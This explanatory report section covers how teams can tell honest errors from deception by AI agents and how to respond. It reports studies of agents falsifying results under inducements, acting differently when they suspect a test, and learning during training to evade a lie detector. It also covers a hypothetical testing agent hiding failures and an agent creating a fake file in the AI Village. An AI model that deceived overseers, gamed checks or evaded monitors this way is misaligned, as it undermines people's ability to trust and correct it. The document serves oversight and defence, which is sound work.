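A language model can respond differently each time to the same prompt, so a single rerun shows very little. Suppose that the testing agent makes 8 false reports in 20 reruns when it gets credit for a clean result, and 2 in 20 when it doesn't. If the credit made no difference, at least 8 of the 10 false reports would fall in the first group by chance about 3% of the time. Rare behaviour takes many more runs to detect, since an agent that deceives 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never doing so in 50 reruns.

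After Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie, the number of agents that revealed their employee's lack of preparation fell from 20 to 5 in 100, but most of this apparent effect was noise. Half of the original 20 agents came from one model, Qwen3.8-Flash. When the researchers reran that model without the new instruction, an average of only about 3 of its 20 agents revealed the lack of preparation, instead of 10. Rerunning an incident may be impossible if developers have since changed or withdrawn the model.

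Even if reruns with and without the credit differ reliably, the cause of the original false report remains uncertain. Suppose that many reruns produce false reports 40% of the time with the credit and 10% of the time without it. If the credit never prevents a false report, it accounts for 30 of every 40 that occur when it is present, so there is still a one in four chance that the original false report had another cause.

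Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the main Trilemma scenario, 26% of agents treated the situation, the people or the data as artificial in their written reasoning. Most of them were DeepSeek models. Among Alice's and Carol's agents, 83% of those with such suspicions deceived, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness of a simulation. Most of the gap came from differences between models, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. An agent could also recognise a test without writing that it had.

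It is difficult to change only one thing in a rerun when the evidence is a story. Taraz and colleagues changed Alice's reason for not wanting to work with Bob from harassment to a dislike of his accent. Her agent became much more willing to let her work with him, and she ended up on the rollout in 6 of 8 runs instead of none. But her friends' replies also changed. They believed her about the harassment, but objected to the remark about the accent. In several runs, the agent used those objections to justify giving her wishes less weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of her reason.

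Finally, reruns can test only the motives that somebody has thought of. Suppose the testing agent hides failures because it wants a particular change to reach the payment system. Removing the credit for clean results, making the log clearer or repairing the tool would not affect its reports. If the team assumed it had considered every motive, it might decide that the agent was unreliable rather than deceptive and let it continue testing payment code.

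## Choosing the response

A team often has to act before anyone knows why an agent sent a false report. Reruns take time, and the team must decide whether the testing agent should keep checking payment code in the meantime. The right choice depends on how likely deception is and how much harm each wrong choice would do.

### Fixing errors and containing deceivers

If the testing agent misread the log, the team should correct the report and then change whatever caused the mistake. It can add a plain count of failures to the log, repair a broken tool, resolve conflicting instructions, or have a second agent read the most important logs.

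*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind. A chatbot asks a booking agent, in ordinary prose, for a flight to Sydney. The request doesn't mention a departure airport or a cabin class, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a field for each detail, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask. Replacing either agent would not have helped, because a new pair could have made the same mistake.

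If an agent is deceptive, the team should isolate it by cutting off its tools, passwords and shared files, and by stopping teammates from acting on its messages. If the agent supervises helpers, they may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shutting down a supervisor also shut down its helpers, with time limits to stop any that miss the signal. Other agents that run the same model under the same instructions may have the same motive, so isolating one copy may not be enough.

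The team also has to review the agent's past work. After an honest error with a known cause, it can limit the review to work the same cause affected, such as every report since the log format changed. After a deception, it has to doubt every report the agent had a reason to falsify, including those that looked correct, and should first check the ones that could do the most harm. Teammates may also have built on these reports. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag through every later step, so investigators can find whatever depends on a bad source.

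Finally, the team should be careful about what a suspected agent learns. An honest agent needs to know which line it misread, but a deceiver could use the same explanation to learn which lie failed and how the team noticed. One compromise is to tell the agent which tests failed, but not which other reports the team is examining or how it discovered the failures. The team should also save the logs before it questions the agent, and keep the investigation out of any chat or file that the agent can read.

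Even when the diagnosis is right, isolating an agent may deprive the team of a useful worker, as Xie and colleagues' results on programming tasks suggested.

### What each response costs

Suppose the team has three options, with these costs in hours of work:

| Response | Cost if the agent is honest | Cost if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent and continue | 1 | 200 |
| Isolate the agent | 10 | 10 |
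| Keep the agent working but verify its reports independently | 3 | 20 |

The 200 hours are for repairing the damage a deceptive agent would do if the team only corrected the agent. Verification takes more work with a deceptive agent because the team also has to deal with the false reports the team catches.

If the probability of deception is *p*, the expected costs are

correct: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 200 = 1 + 199*p*,

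isolate: 10,

verify: (1 − *p*) × 3 + *p* × 20 = 3 + 17*p*.

If the team can only correct or isolate an agent, it should isolate the agent when 1 + 199*p* is more than 10, or when *p* is above 9/199 (about 4.5%). This rule is harsh because, among agents with a 5% probability of deception, 19 of every 20 that the team isolates will be honest.

Verification has a lower expected loss than correction when *p* is above 2/182 (about 1.1%), and than isolation when *p* is below 7/17 (about 41%). In the earlier example, three false reports in a row raised the probability of deception to 39%, so the team could still keep the agent and verify its work.

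Quick verification also makes a diagnosis less valuable. Suppose a perfect test could tell the team whether an agent was deceptive. The team would correct the honest agents and isolate the deceptive ones, spending an expected 1 + 9*p* hours, or 1.4 hours when *p* is 4.5%. The test would save 8.6 hours compared with the 10 the team would spend without verification, but only 2.4 hours compared with the 3.8 it would spend with verification.

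These figures are invented, and the 200 hours of damage matters most. If the agent had fewer permissions and could do only 50 hours of damage, the threshold for isolating it without verification would rise from 4.5% to 18%. A team that cannot tell whether an agent is deceptive can therefore still reduce the harm of guessing wrong by limiting the agent's permissions.

The table also assumes that verification catches nearly everything. If one harmful report in ten got through and did the full 200 hours of damage, verifying a deceptive agent's work would lead to an average loss of 38 hours instead of 20. Verification would then be the best choice only between about 1.2% and 20%.

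### When nobody can check cheaply

Some claims take as much work to check as to establish. In the example, verification is never the best option if it takes more than about 9 hours with an honest agent and 17 hours more with a deceptive one. Other claims have no second source, such as a report of a fault that only the testing agent saw and nobody can reproduce.

Harm can also occur before the check. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot by itself undo a purchase from another organisation or take back data it has sent. They recommend a waiting period before such transactions become final, so that people have time to verify them.

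A second agent may make the same mistake as the one it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Human reviewers, by contrast, tire and begin to approve requests automatically. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing less important agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

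Deception may be most common where checking is hardest. When Xu and colleagues added pressure, rewards or other inducements to their tasks, agents deceived in 37% of software engineering cases, but in 73% to 74% of cases in medicine, law and finance. They suggest the rates differ because tests can expose a false claim about a program, while a false claim about a medical or legal procedure may come to light only after someone reconstructs many steps. However, the tasks differed in other ways, and some models did not fit the pattern. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 64% of coding tasks with an inducement and in only 36% of tasks that involved reporting on tool use.

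When verification is impossible or would take too much time or too many resources, the team must again choose between correcting the agent and isolating it, and evidence about the agent's motive becomes much more valuable.

### Whether intent should matter

One view is that a team should respond only to what an agent did and the harm it caused. A faulty change stops customers from paying whether the testing agent misread the log or hid the failures. The team can observe the false report and its consequences, but it usually has only weak evidence about intent. It can also apply a rule based on conduct immediately and to every agent alike. Byzantine consensus and contrite tit-for-tat both work this way, since neither requires anyone to know why a member failed.

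A rule based on intent would also reward deceivers for looking mistaken. If the team isolates liars but only corrects agents that misread logs, a deceptive agent that gets caught has an incentive to claim it misread the log. The team usually cannot disprove this, so it would treat the best liars as gently as honest agents.

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which harm alone was enough to justify acting against an agent. In the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it contained the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Hallucination is an honest error, but the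 organisers eventually banned o3 "after months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information" because it had become too disruptive to keep.

The opposing view is that two agents with the same record can behave very differently once the team responds. Suppose that an honest testing agent and a deceptive one each make 10 false reports per 100 changes, and that the deceptive one aims only to get credit for finished work. The team decides to recheck the 50 most important of every 100 changes. If the honest agent's errors fall at random, the team will catch about 5 of its 10 false reports, which halves the harm from error. If the deceptive agent knows the rule, it can put all 10 of its false reports among the other 50 changes, and rechecking won't reduce the harm from deception because the team will catch none of them.

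If the team instead rechecks 50 changes at random and keeps the selection secret, the deceptive agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all 10 false reports through. But this leaves about half of the most important changes unchecked, which is a poor policy if the agent is honest. So even a team that cares only about harm would do better if it knew the agent's intent.

Supporters of the first view can reply that the team only needs to watch whether false reports move when the checks move. This evidence would be useful, but collecting it may take many tasks, and a deceiver could do its 200 hours of damage in one. An honest agent may also change, becoming more careful or so cautious that it reports failures that did not occur.

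The two views fit different decisions. When a false report could do serious harm, the team should contain the agent before learning its motive, because the team can use the cost table with only a probability of deception. Intent matters more afterwards, when the team decides how much past work to review, what to tell the agent, and whether repairing a tool is enough reason to let the agent return.

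A team working with agents from unknown organisations may never determine whether a failure was an honest error or deception. Reid and colleagues advise teams to "assume zero trust" when they cannot tell poor coordination from an attack. They cite a benchmark based on the party game *Werewolf*, in which the agents playing deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for skilled human players.

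### How punishing errors teaches concealment

Safety engineers have a further reason to separate honest errors from deliberate ones. If a company punishes every mistake, its employees will hide their mistakes, and the company will not learn what needs fixing. In a *just culture*, employees can report honest mistakes without punishment, but the company still disciplines deliberate or reckless acts. In 1997, the psychologist James Reason proposed a series of questions for deciding which kind of act has occurred. Most of them have an equivalent for a testing agent:

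| Question about a person | Equivalent for the testing agent |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend the harm? | Do false reports disappear in reruns that remove the motive? |
| Was the person impaired? | Did the agent have a broken tool or a corrupted memory? |
| Did the person knowingly break a clear and workable rule? | Could the agent read the log correctly, and were its instructions consistent? |
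| Would a similarly qualified colleague have done the same? | Do other agents make the same false report from the same log? |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Has the agent made similar false reports before? |

The question of whether colleagues would have done the same is called the substitution test. If most would have, the fault probably lies in the job rather than the person. A software team can run this test instead of imagining the answer, but it should use different models. If 20 copies of the testing agent all report a false pass, the log may be confusing, or the copies may all have the same motive to hide failures.

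An agent has no career to protect, but training can have a similar effect to punishment, because it makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose that an agent has failed at a task and can either admit it or report success. A false report scores 2 if nobody detects it and −1 if somebody does. If a detector catches a share *q* of false reports, the average score for concealment is

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*.

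Whether concealment pays depends on what the agent would score for admitting the failure:

| Score for admitting the failure | Concealment pays if the detector catches less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% of false reports |
| 0 | 67% of false reports |
| −1 | 100% of false reports |

If admitting a failure costs as much as a detected lie, concealment pays unless the detector is perfect.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with the scores in the top row, giving 1 for a truthful answer. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. For the lie detector, they used a probe on the activations of a small Llama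 model. They used it only when labelling the training examples, to simulate human raters who prefer a lie unless the detector alerts them to it.

Models trained with GRPO, a method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, lied more than 85% of the time once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70%. If every lie had the same chance of getting caught, lying would raise a model's average score only when the detector caught less than a third of lies, but these models had learned which lies it would miss. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, while a model trained with one that caught 95% lied in 8%.

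The rate of lying depended heavily on the training method. DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers and gives it less opportunity to experiment, kept the rate below 25% at realistic levels of detection. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for departing from the original model pushed lying towards zero. When Cundy and Gleave weakened this penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a very weak penalty, the answers all followed one template, beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

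Trying to protect honest agents from false accusations could backfire in such training. The detector caught about 91% of lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of truthful answers, but only about 68% when it was set to flag 0.1%. The lower detection rate is in the range where GRPO models learned to lie.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the training method allows little experimentation, the penalty for departing from an honest model is strong, and a separate monitor is kept out of training. They tested only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they suspect that larger models would need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of training altogether. This rule is safer for anyone who cannot meet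 all four of Cundy and Gleave's conditions.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to evade a detector without being told to, and perhaps without planning to. This weakens the claim that only deceivers adapt, because training can turn an honest agent into one that conceals. However, the experiment punished detected lies, not honest errors, so it does not test the lower rows of the scoring table.

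Teams that never train a model can create the same pressure. If an operator rewrites the testing agent's instructions whenever it reports a failure and keeps them whenever it reports success, the operator will end up with the instructions that produce the fewest reported failures, which may not be the ones that produce the fewest actual failures.

Removing punishments may not be enough either. In Xu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, the prospect of a gain raised deception more than any other inducement in eight of nine models. Pressure, such as the threat of a penalty, had the smallest effect in seven of the nine, though it still increased deception in all of them. A team that stops punishing failed tests but still rewards clean reports would leave the stronger incentive to deceive in place.

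### Repairing trust

The best way for a person to regain trust after letting others down depends on what those others think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter said that the applicant had once filed a tax return that understated a client's gains. Depending on the version, she had supposedly done this either on purpose or because she did not know the tax rules well enough. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

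An apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned her competence, and a denial worked better when it concerned her integrity. The difference appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her, and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or in a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to how people interpret a single act. Most people accept that a competent accountant can make a mistake, so an admission does little damage and the promise to improve counts for more. But they assume that only a dishonest person would cheat, so they take an admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty. In a second study, the students learned whether the applicant was guilty. Trust recovered better when she had apologised and was guilty, or had denied the accusation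 and was innocent.

Later work supports the distinction. According to Fuoli et al., experiments on trust between people have consistently found that denial can work better than apology after an accusation of deliberate abuse. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that silence is a poor response in both cases, because it neither contradicts the accusation nor promises improvement.

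These findings may apply to people who supervise agents, since supervisors could judge an agent's denial much as they would a person's. That would be a problem, because the studies measured how much trust an answer restored, not whether the accused deserved it. A deceptive agent would gain most from a confident denial, which a language model can easily produce.

The reasoning behind the human result also fits agents poorly. People treat one dishonest act as a sign of lasting character, but an agent's honesty can depend almost entirely on its task. In Xu and colleagues' long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in about 3% of neutral cases and in more than 99% of those with an inducement. One lie from such an agent is strong evidence of how it behaves under those conditions but weak evidence of its behavior elsewhere. A month of honest reports on routine work would also be a poor reason to return it to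 a job where it could gain from lying.

An agent's apology should count for little when a team decides whether to trust it again, especially since apologies predicted better behaviour in some models and worse in others. A change that someone can test is a better basis. If the testing agent misread the log, the team can give it a clearer one and test it on old logs with known results. If it hid failures for credit, the team can remove the credit and check its reports on tasks where it was previously tempted to hide them.

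### Guidance on incidents that involve several agents

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute prepared their report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. The report does not commit the government to any policy. Its advice depends on who controls the agents.

When one organisation runs all the agents, Reid and colleagues recommend regularly saving the state of long tasks so that the team can return to the last state known to be good. The people reviewing the agents' work need authority to stop an agent, pause a job, withdraw access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, and switch to manual work. Every agent should have its own identity, so that the logs distinguish it from other copies of the same model, and a named person should be responsible for it. These measures help establish which agent caused a failure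 and who answers for it, but not whether the agent meant to deceive, and most of them work equally well whether it did or not.

When several organisations share a system, none of them can stop every agent or read every log. Reid and colleagues advise them to agree on a joint response plan before anything goes wrong, report incidents to one another, and sign the records of what their own agents did. Their contract should also say who settles disputes, since each side may claim that its agent acted correctly.

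On the open internet, an organisation can limit its own agents' spending, speed and access to tools, but it cannot shut down anyone else's agents. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading during a crash, and computer security teams coordinate their responses to attacks. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent that could stop a failure from spreading among agents on many platforms. They add that an operator who ordered such a halt might have no legal protection against claims over the interruption.
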